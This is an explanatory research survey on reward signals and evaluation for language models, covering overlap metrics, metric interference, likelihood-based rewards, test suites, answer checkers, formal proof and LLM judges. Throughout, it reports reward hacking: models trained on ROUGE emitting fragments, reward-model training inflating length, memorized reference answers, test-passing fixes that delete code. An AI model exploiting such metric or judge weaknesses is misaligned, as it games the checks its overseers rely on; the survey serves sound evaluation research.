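For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10. The table gives their ratings and the results of a similar experiment two years later, from *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019). The two studies used different raters, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

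| Study | Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus | Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Paulus | ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Paulus | Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Scialom | Supervised only | 42.24 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Scialom | With ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Scialom | With question-answering reward | 42.71 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

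In both studies, the ROUGE-L reward produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable summaries. In one of Paulus and colleagues' examples, about the racing driver Jenson Button, the ROUGE-trained model's summary starts well but breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scores 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary.

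The ROUGE-L formula suggests why the metric can reward fragments. For a reference of m words, a summary of n words and a longest common subsequence of L words, the score is F = 2L/(m + n). Adding one word raises n by 1, and raises L by 1 with some probability p. The expected score goes up if p is greater than F/2. At a score of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 20% chance of extending the match. Common words such as "the" and "in" may often meet that threshold, and since ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, they can count without being part of a complete sentence. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

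Their remedy was to keep the ordinary supervised loss during reward training:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{supervised}}$$

"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" also trains a model on a mix of the supervised loss and a reinforcement learning loss that rewards ROUGE. It sets γ, the weight on the reinforcement learning loss, to 0.9984. Because γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, this value doesn't mean that the supervised loss hardly counts. The mixed model kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain from reinforcement learning alone, and people rated it slightly above the supervised model on both readability and relevance.

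Mixing in supervised loss doesn't always work, however. Scialom and colleagues kept some of it in all their reward-trained models, including the one whose readability fell to 2.14. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles. The ROUGE-trained model's summaries often began reasonably and became meaningless as they went on.

Scialom and colleagues got better results by changing the reward. They blanked out names in the source article and had a question-answering model try to fill them in from the summary alone. The new reward combined the accuracy of those answers, the model's confidence in the right ones, and ROUGE-L. Relevance rose even though ROUGE-L increased by only half a point, and readability stayed about the same. On the summaries that Paulus and colleagues' raters had scored, the confidence measure had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance,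 compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

### BLEU as a reward for chat models

The strongest evidence for overlap rewards comes from Chang and colleagues. They first tested whether BLEU could predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. They used 889 pairs, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. They computed each answer's BLEU score against references written by language models and treated the higher-scoring answer as the predicted preference.

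| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6%, which would put BLEU even closer to it. With this many pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU's lead over the length rule is clear and its gap to the reward models is small. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score did better than either alone, which suggests they measure partly different things.

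BLEU can reward an answer for following instructions and getting facts right. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The preferred answer shared the two language labels and the figure 6.1 with the reference, which raised its BLEU score.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using the dataset's own references. People wrote just under half of the references in the larger pool these prompts came from. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks.

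| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised tuning, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward produced almost 90% of the gain from training with the reward model, and BLEU is up to 48 times faster to compute. Random rewards barely helped the 7B model and made the 3B model worse. Random rewards had greatly improved a different Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics, but these results rule out the explanation that BLEU helped only because any reward would have.

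With the same number of training steps, supervised tuning on the references did slightly better than the BLEU reward on Qwen2.5-7B and clearly better on Qwen2.5-3B. The references therefore contain much of what the models needed to learn, and rewarding BLEU is one way to teach it. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, because matching the steps meant going through the same data nine times in supervised tuning, while GRPO has to generate eight answers per prompt.

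### Were the BLEU-trained answers really better?

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored all four benchmarks, and the style of the answers could have influenced its scores. About 71% of the BLEU-trained 7B model's answers used Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text, compared with 91% for the version trained with a reward model and 48% after one pass of supervised tuning. Chang and colleagues therefore also checked the answers for factual accuracy and asked people to judge them.

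The fact check used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for supporting evidence. Its score reflects both the share of claims that have support and whether the answer contains enough supported claims. The models were all versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Question set | Questions | Supervised, one pass | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 200 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
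| LongFact | 100 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 100 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. But VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question. When asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong birth date, wrongly said she was still alive in October 2023, and never stated an age. VeriScore extracted 19 claims from this answer and marked only three as unsupported. Claims that didn't answer the question, such as that she had lived through the First World War, still counted as supported.

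For the human evaluation, two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B models, without knowing which model had written which answer. Neither author had helped set up the task or seen any outputs before. One rated the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of the pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

Those percentages include ties, so 50% doesn't mean that the models were equal. For the annotator at 52.5%, the reward-model version won the other 47.5% of pairs outright. If that annotator called more than 5% of the pairs a tie, the reward-model version won more often than it lost. That many ties is likely, because both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 pairs. Their agreement in those pairs was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34). The evaluation supports the claim that the two models were similar in quality, though a moderate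 difference in either direction remains possible.

### When a BLEU reward works

The result depends heavily on who wrote the references. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on references from different sources.

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
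| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was one of the strongest models on the list, but training on its references barely improved on the starting model's 34.3. Length is a likely reason. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512. Against a 670-token reference, lengthening an answer from 250 to 500 tokens multiplies its BLEU by almost four through the brevity penalty alone, so the reward trains the model to write more regardless of content.

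The choice of prompts matters too. Training on the 1,000 prompts where the starting model's BLEU was lowest gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for prompts where BLEU was already high. The starting model sometimes failed completely on hard prompts. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, it wrote about Python code with some Korean mixed in. Word overlap can easily separate such a failure from an answer on the right topic. Where the answers already resemble the references, the remaining differences in BLEU probably reflect style more than quality.

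Across 18,219 Chatbot Arena comparisons, BLEU predicted users' preferences well for writing and code but poorly for mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to equivalent expressions that look different. Making the model reason before it answered also lowered the benchmark average from 45.3 to 38.6, although this experiment changed other settings too. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that training on overlap, or scoring well on it, makes a model better at solving problems.

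Chang and colleagues also avoided a basic mistake, because they didn't use BLEU to show that training on BLEU had worked.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this mistake metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs when someone uses the same metric, or a related one, both to influence a model's outputs and to evaluate them. The metric can influence outputs through training or through the choice among finished outputs.

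In an English–Chinese translation experiment, a model generated 20 translations of each sentence, and the output was the one that a metric scored as most similar on average to the others. Besides BLEU, the metrics included COMET and BLEURT, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

| How the program chose the translation | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
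| By COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| By BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |
| By BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by more than a point. According to earlier research, people would normally prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time with a gap that size. BLEU fell by more than four points, though that alone doesn't prove the translations were worse. Human rankings from a 2024 translation competition are better evidence. A system that used COMET in this way came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human judges didn't rank it first in all of them.

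LLM judges have the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 picked Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Researchers often try to avoid interference by tuning on one metric and testing on another. This works only if the two don't share errors. Suppose each metric's score is the sum of true quality, an error that both metrics share, and its own noise, and that these three parts are independent and have equal variance. The metrics then have a correlation of 2/3, not far from the 0.75 that Pombal and colleagues found between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. If choosing by one metric raises its score by 3 points, on average 1 point comes from quality, 1 from the shared error and 1 from noise. The other metric then rises by 2 points on average, twice the true gain.

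COMET and similar metrics share training data and design, so they are likely to have quirks in common. Selecting translations with BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to the change in chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, but less than selecting with COMET itself did.

A very different metric may lack this quirk but still be inaccurate. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric's comparisons of the COMET-based competition system with its rivals matched human comparisons, including their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, COMET scored 0.828, two related neural metrics scored 0.820 and 0.822, and chrF scored 0.596, so switching from COMET to any one of the other three would not have helped.

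Their correction, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET would have been without the interference:

1. It takes translations that no metric helped to choose and scores them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. It trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the affected system, it replaces the actual COMET score with the prediction.

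If COMET is high but the other metrics are not, the corrected score falls. The method needs no human ratings, but it requires knowing which metric interfered, and it can't remove inflation that the other metrics share. The corrected score's agreement with human comparisons was 0.828 overall, essentially the same as COMET's. Among the strongest systems, it was 0.685, against 0.678 for COMET. Some variants did better, up to 0.866, though this was the best of many combinations.

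Interference through training may be milder. Pombal and colleagues used three metrics to select training data for a small translation model. Models trained on the selected data also beat one trained on a random sample on most other metrics, so part of the gain was probably real. But on each of the three metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored best, which made it hard to tell which selection was best. They did not test preference training, which they describe as another form of interference.

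### Learned similarity scores

Newer rewards still use a reference but don't count overlapping words. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained PrefBERT, a small language model, on about 19,000 rated answers. It reads a reference and an answer together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. They then used PrefBERT as a reward in GRPO and compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a reward model that doesn't use references. The table shows ratings out of 5 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

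| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward lowered GPT-4's ratings and left human ratings about the same. For a 1.5B-parameter model, GPT-4's average rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. Different starting points may explain why this seems to conflict with the BLEU experiment. These models had already learned to follow instructions, and many of the references were casual Reddit answers or the output of an older OpenAI model. Supervised tuning on the same references cut the 3B model's rating from 3.59 to 2.59, so the references were probably worse than what the model could already write, in which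 case becoming more similar to them would make its answers worse.

Training with the reward model failed in a different way. By step 60, the 3B model was writing answers of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest average score of any trained model's, but people rated them well below the starting model's. If the LLM judge and the reward model both favour length, the judge's scores can't show that training has exploited that preference.

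PrefBERT can give credit to a good answer that is worded differently from the reference, and it didn't cause the same growth in length. Its human ratings need some caution, however, because four of the authors did the rating, though they didn't see the models' names, and they covered only 150 prompts. PrefBERT's overall average of 3.36 is also lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), which is impossible if the overall figure covers the same ratings.

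Training can also exploit features that a learned score favors. The share of answers that followed a Markdown structure rose from 29% to 81% with PrefBERT. Annotators often found those answers more readable, so this may have been a real improvement, but a model could also learn to add headings to a poor answer.

### How likely is the reference answer?

Another group of rewards measures how likely the model is to give the reference answer after its reasoning. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that this is useful for long proofs, which a program can't check by simply matching them against the reference, as it can with a short numerical answer.

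Suppose a model reads question x, writes reasoning z and then gives answer y. If a verifier accepts only the reference answer y*, the expected reward after the reasoning is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf 1[y=y^*]=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) therefore uses this probability as the reward and does without the verifier. In the car question, reasoning that includes the factor of a half should make "24" a likely next answer, while reasoning that forgets it should make "48" likely and "24" unlikely. The correct solution that uses average speed would also get a high reward, despite its low overlap.

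Long answers tend to have very low probabilities because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.005. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a model learns nothing when the reward is this probability and it starts out near zero. The paper also examines the logarithm of the probability divided by the answer's length, which still distinguishes between very unlikely answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the logarithm. It replaces the model's final boxed answer with the correct one and measures how probable that answer is after the model's reasoning.

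*RLPR* (2025) addresses a related problem, that one unexpected synonym can sharply lower the score. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token reference answer have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.01 because the model would have used a different word. Compared with an answer where all ten have 0.9, the product falls by a factor of 90 and the geometric mean falls from 0.90 to 0.57, while the ordinary average falls only to 0.81. *RLPR* reports that the geometric mean is overly sensitive to such variations and uses the individual token probabilities instead.

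Averaging over the reference tokens means that one improbable token barely lowers the score, even if it is the number in "the distance is 24 metres". BERTScore has the same problem. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Direct Reasoning Optimization tries to fix this by giving more weight to reference tokens whose probability varies from one attempt to the next. The probability of "24" should vary a lot depending on the reasoning, while that of "the" should hardly change.

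Most of these rewards never score the answer the model wrote. Reasoning that gives the reference answer "24" a probability of 0.4 earns a fairly high reward even if the model would answer "48" the other 60% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) addresses this by measuring how likely the model is to produce the reference answer given the answer it has already produced. An identical or closely consistent answer should make the reference more likely and so get a higher reward. But this depends on how well the model recognizes which answers agree, and a weak model might treat 24 and 48 as near equivalents.

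The model can also give the reference answer a high probability without sound reasoning. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 makes "1/4" a very likely answer, so this invalid step would be rewarded as much as a valid one. The reward also comes from the model being trained. After enough passes through the same questions, the model may remember the reference answers and give them a high probability regardless of its reasoning. On open questions, a correct answer that differs from the reference still gets little credit. This concern motivates *DARL* (2026), which tries to encourage more varied answers.

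Rewarding a model's confidence in its own text, instead of overlap with a reference, favours predictable writing. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that if each token's reward is its log-probability under a fixed model, the best strategy is to choose that model's most likely token at every step. In writing tasks, this reward pushed the model towards formulaic, less varied text. They reduced the effect by adding a bonus for tokens that had become more likely after tuning on good writing, and by shrinking that bonus for tokens that were already very likely.

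Both versions raised benchmark scores. On LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, a tuned Qwen2.5-7B model's score rose from 83.1 to 84.5 with the plain confidence reward and to 86.3 with the corrected one. An LLM judge gave those scores, so the plain reward could raise them despite the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues observed.

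## What should be measured instead of overlap?

Researchers can replace an overlap score with a check of the property they care about. They can run a model's programs to find out whether training made it better at writing ones that work. To find out whether it reasons better, they have to examine the steps in its reasoning.

These checks also sometimes reject correct solutions (false rejections) or accept wrong ones (false acceptances). Researchers can estimate both rates by running the checks on solutions whose correctness they already know.

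### Running the code

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that passes has handled those inputs correctly, but it may still fail on others.

A model's outputs vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. They collect n programs for each problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate

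$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb E_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k different programs, picked at random from the n, all fail. Suppose 3 out of 10 programs pass. There are 252 ways to pick five programs from the ten, and 21 ways to pick five from the seven that fail, so

$$\text{pass@}1=1-\frac{7}{10}=0.30,\qquad \text{pass@}5=1-\frac{21}{252}\approx0.92$$

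A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this simpler formula underestimates pass@k on average, while the formula with binomial coefficients is unbiased for any n ≥ k.

Reporting more than one value of k helps, because training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar score, with partial credit, on physics problems. Supervised tuning followed by GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score from 30.0% to 32.8%. With many attempts per problem, the trained model scored lower than its starting model.

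Overlap can still have a minor role in code generation. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses pass@1 as its main measure and CodeBLEU only as a smoother signal of whether training is stable, never to choose between models.

### How good are the tests?

A thin test suite accepts wrong programs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests on AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Five AI coding agents wrote new tests for the same problems, and each agent saw only the problem statement and one human solution.

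A program counted as faulty only if it crashed or gave a wrong result on an input that the problem statement allows. The researchers established the right result by running eight accepted solutions, and used brute-force programs when their outputs differed. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty programs (2.9% of the sample), and all five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). The true number could be higher, since the agents may have missed bugs too. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests still caught slightly more bugs than any one agent's tests.

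Other test suites let through far more incorrect code. *Probe to Generate* (2026) cites a finding that 29.6% of the fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, did not behave correctly. It also reports that pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP drop by 15% to 20% under stronger tests.

Research on automatic bug fixing distinguishes plausible fixes, which pass the tests, from correct ones. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) found that many of the plausible fixes from its search tools simply delete a statement, which is usually nonsensical but can be enough to make a test suite pass.

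*TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures test quality in two ways. The validity rate is the share of tests that a correct program passes. If it passes 19 of 20 tests, the validity rate is 95%. The mutation score uses mutants, which are copies of the program with a fault inserted, and is the share of them that fail at least one valid test. If 50 of 67 mutants fail at least one of those 19 tests, the mutation score is about 75%. The score leaves out invalid tests because a test that every program fails would raise it to 100%.

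Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a weaker sign of test quality. A test that checks only whether the program finishes without crashing may run most of the code and still accept almost anything. *ProgramBench* (2026) therefore also tried its tests on a trivially wrong program. That program passed 18.5% of the tests on average, or 3.7% once the tests had to follow rules about what each must check.

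Tests can also reject correct programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that test suites written by language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, mostly because the tests expected wrong results. The suites also rejected most wrong programs, so trying them only on wrong programs would not have revealed this fault. The false-rejection rate was 58% to 92% without first checking each suite on known correct solutions, and at most 5% with that check.

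Tests written by people have this problem too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of them. For example, one set of tests imports a function, "get_annotation", that isn't in the problem description, so the tests reject a working fix that uses a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description.

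These were unusually hard problems, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the 500 would be affected. The flaws also help models that have memorized relevant details. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the unstated parameter name from the software's release notes.

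### Checking final answers

An answer checker compares the final answer in a model's output with the reference answer and ignores the rest of the output. The reasoning may be invalid even when the answers match, as in the acceleration example.

The checker has to find the answer before grading it, and this step can distort results, since most of the gain that Lyu regraded came from where models had written their answers. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) used an LLM judge with detailed rules for physics answers. The judge copies out the model's final answer, then compares it with the reference in one sentence before giving a verdict. An output with several final answers counts as wrong.

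The next step is to decide which answers count as equal. Lilienthal and colleagues' judge converts units and allows a relative error of about 2%, so 119.3 matches 120. A tolerance like this accepts rounding differences but also some mistakes. For example, if an answer is proportional to gravitational acceleration, using 10 m/s² instead of 9.81 changes it by only 1.9%.

Formulas are harder to compare because one quantity can have many correct expressions. For a car that starts from rest, the distance is ½*at*², but ½*vt* is also right if *v* is the final speed. A program that only rearranges symbols can't match the two unless it is also given *v* = *at*.

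Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided this difficulty in a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They supplied values for the quantities in each problem, including irrelevant ones, and asked for a number. They had considered having a language model translate each formula into standard notation for a symbolic algebra program, but decided that this would introduce its own errors.

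In the car example, *a* = 3, *t* = 4 and *v* = 12 give 24 for both formulas. The wrong formula 2*at* also gives 24 at these values, so less convenient numbers, or several sets of them, are safer. Numbers also don't remove every ambiguity. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two questions that didn't specify a convention, and their answer key had to allow for more than one choice.

Two checkers can disagree about which answers are right. Lilienthal and colleagues scored 91,930 answers with two LLM judges, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The judges agreed on 97.7% of the answers, but mostly on wrong ones, since only about 10% were right. Haiku rejected about 13% of the answers that GPT-oss accepted, and GPT-oss rejected about 10% of those that Haiku accepted. These would be GPT-oss's error rates if Haiku were always right, which nobody has shown. In *Physics-R1*,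 the choice of judge affected some scores much more.

### When the reference is wrong

A checker can't be more accurate than the reference answers it uses. Chandra and colleagues first thought that the strongest system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Codex tools, had gotten several problems wrong. When the experts who had supplied those problems looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to all of those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

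Wrong reference answers matter most for strong models. If 4 of 50 were wrong, a perfect model would score 92%, and a model that repeated the experts' mistakes would score higher.

Reviewing only the answers a checker has rejected misses some of these errors. If the model and the expert made the same mistake, their answers match, so nobody reviews them. Such matches are probably rare in *TheoPhysEval* because its answers are hard to guess. They are more likely with textbook problems, where the model may have learned from the same faulty solution.

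Agreement between several reference solutions helps but isn't proof. In the AtCoder study, the eight accepted solutions were sometimes wrong together. Xie and colleagues compared the eight solutions' results with those of up to 80 more accepted programs per problem. They withdrew 125 claims that a program was wrong because most of the additional programs gave the same result as that program. All but two of these claims concerned a single problem.

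### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions, the definitions and the system's axioms. Lean needs no reference solution, so a proof isn't penalized for using a completely new method.

This makes it possible to check solutions to problems that nobody has solved before. In November 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-verified AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Sophie Huiberts reported in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!". An overlap score could not have evaluated it because there was no earlier disproof to compare it with.

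The formal statement must match the original question. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polyhedra, the higher-dimensional versions of shapes such as cubes and pyramids. It held that the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of facets *n* and the dimension *d*. A disproof has to rule out every polynomial. If someone wrote the single bound *n* − *d* into the formal statement, a valid proof would refute only the original Hirsch conjecture, which Francisco Santos had already disproved in 2010.

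Small slips in translation can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because Lean will accept a proof of any statement from them. Lean can't detect when a statement differs from its intended meaning, so someone who understands the question has to compare the two.

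In physics, a formal proof can show that a result follows from laws and assumptions, but not that those laws and assumptions fit the problem. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to a training method that checks each step with a theorem prover. A model could misread the problem, reason validly from its misreading and still earn the reward.

### Checking the steps

A step checker examines each step as well as the final answer, so it can find invalid reasoning behind a correct answer or give credit for sound work before a late mistake. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, GPT-4o checked the steps by identifying the first wrong one. DoVerifier's checks are exact, but it handles only single expressions about cause and effect.

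Yang and colleagues built a program that tests the physics in a solution. The model writes its working as pseudocode, which a small language model translates into Python. The program then runs an average of about seven tests on it, using templates for 147 physical laws. The tests cover three things:

- whether the quantities obey relations such as conservation of energy;
- whether the intermediate steps agree with one another and with the result;
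- whether the results change as expected when the inputs change.

In one problem, a charged ball moves up a quarter-circle track of radius *R* in an electric field. Gravity does work −*mgR* on the ball and the field does 2*mgR*, so the ball's kinetic energy should rise by *mgR*. The vertical forces cancel, but a faulty solution ignored the horizontal part of the electric force and so gave a constant speed. That implies no change in kinetic energy, so the solution failed the energy test. The solution then gave a trajectory consistent with the wrong speed, so checking whether its steps agreed with each other would not have caught the error.

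Yang and colleagues compared the program's marks with whether the final answers were right. Among solutions with correct answers and code that ran, the program gave 89.7% full marks, 5.4% partial marks and 4.9% no marks. They report a false-acceptance rate of 15.8%.

Two of their examples show how these errors happen. In a problem about a gas, a correct solution defined work as done on the gas, while the tests defined it as done by the gas. The solution's signs were therefore reversed, so it failed four of nine tests and scored 0.56. In a circuit problem, a solution correctly calculated two frequencies and the difference between them, but wrote R/(2L) instead of R/L in its final answer. It got full marks because the program did not check the final formula.

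The 4.9% probably understates how often the program rejects sound work, because it leaves out solutions whose code failed to run, and 11.8% of all solutions scored zero for that reason. Because final answers are the standard, catching bad reasoning behind a right answer counts as a false rejection. A more direct test would compare the program's judgments with experts' marks for each step.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

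An LLM judge takes a question and an output, often with a reference solution or a rubric (a list of marking criteria), and returns a score or verdict. Judges can assess explanations that can't be checked by running code, and on short factual questions one judge identified wrong answers with much higher precision than ROUGE-L. But a high score shows only that one language model rated the output as meeting the criteria.

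A judge given a reference solution may treat its method as the only acceptable one unless the instructions rule this out. Yang and colleagues' prompt for a physics judge includes the reference answer and working, then lists what deserves credit, starting with "Sound reasoning even if the path differs from the reference". The list also includes correct derivations, consistent units and plausible intermediate results. The judge comments briefly on the solution before scoring it from 1 to 5.

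With this prompt, the average-speed solution to the car problem should get full marks, even though it shares few words with the reference. The prompt is less suited to measuring correctness, because its single score combines the result, the reasoning and the clarity of the explanation. A well-explained solution with a wrong answer could still score 4.

Lilienthal and colleagues give their answer judge a narrower instruction: "Grade the committed value, not the method". The judge must not reject an answer because its derivation differs from the reference, or accept one because its derivation looks sound. To measure both correctness and reasoning, one could judge them separately and report two scores.

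A rubric can divide the judgement further. *PhysMaster* (2025) instructs its judge to list the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't, and to give only reasons based on the rubric. A reader can then see why an answer lost marks and check a disputed item.

More detailed marking doesn't necessarily make a better training reward. Lilienthal and colleagues compared a reward for the right format and answer with a rubric that also covered the physical principle, the units and the reasoning. On their main physics benchmark, one model reached 18.3% accuracy with the simpler reward and 17.8% with the rubric. Another reached 8.5% with the simpler reward and 4.9% with the rubric, though its rubric results varied widely between runs.

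Seeing the reference didn't make the judge a better source of rewards either. Yang and colleagues trained each of three models twice, once with a judge that saw the reference and once with a judge that didn't, then tested them on two physics benchmarks. The version whose judge didn't see the reference scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Most of these differences are small, and the test sets had only about 100 problems each. But the results give some reason to doubt that telling the judge to accept other methods fully solves the problem, since it may still have favoured solutions that resembled the reference.

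### What judges get wrong

Length and style can mislead judges, as the very long answers in the PrefBERT experiment probably misled GPT-4. Judges can also fail at simple comparisons, as GPT-4o did when it rejected many causal expressions that matched the reference exactly.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested LLM judges on SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements about summaries. The judges had to decide whether the source article supported each summary. Their correlations with human labels ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older metric trained for this task.

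Two of the strongest judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. The judges in the study were right about 70% to 74% of the time, according to the human labels. Two judges with that accuracy would agree on only about 60% of yes-or-no questions if they made their mistakes independently. At 89% agreement, both must have given the same wrong verdict on more than a fifth of the summaries. Some of those verdicts may be correct and the human labels wrong, but adding a second judge doesn't provide an independent check.

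Gehrmann argues more broadly that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both estimate the quality of an output. But researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, so they repeat the same mistakes. One benchmark for reward models included difficult pairs of translations, which its developers concluded would require more sophisticated methods. When Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, it picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so a specialized metric is worth testing but isn't always better.

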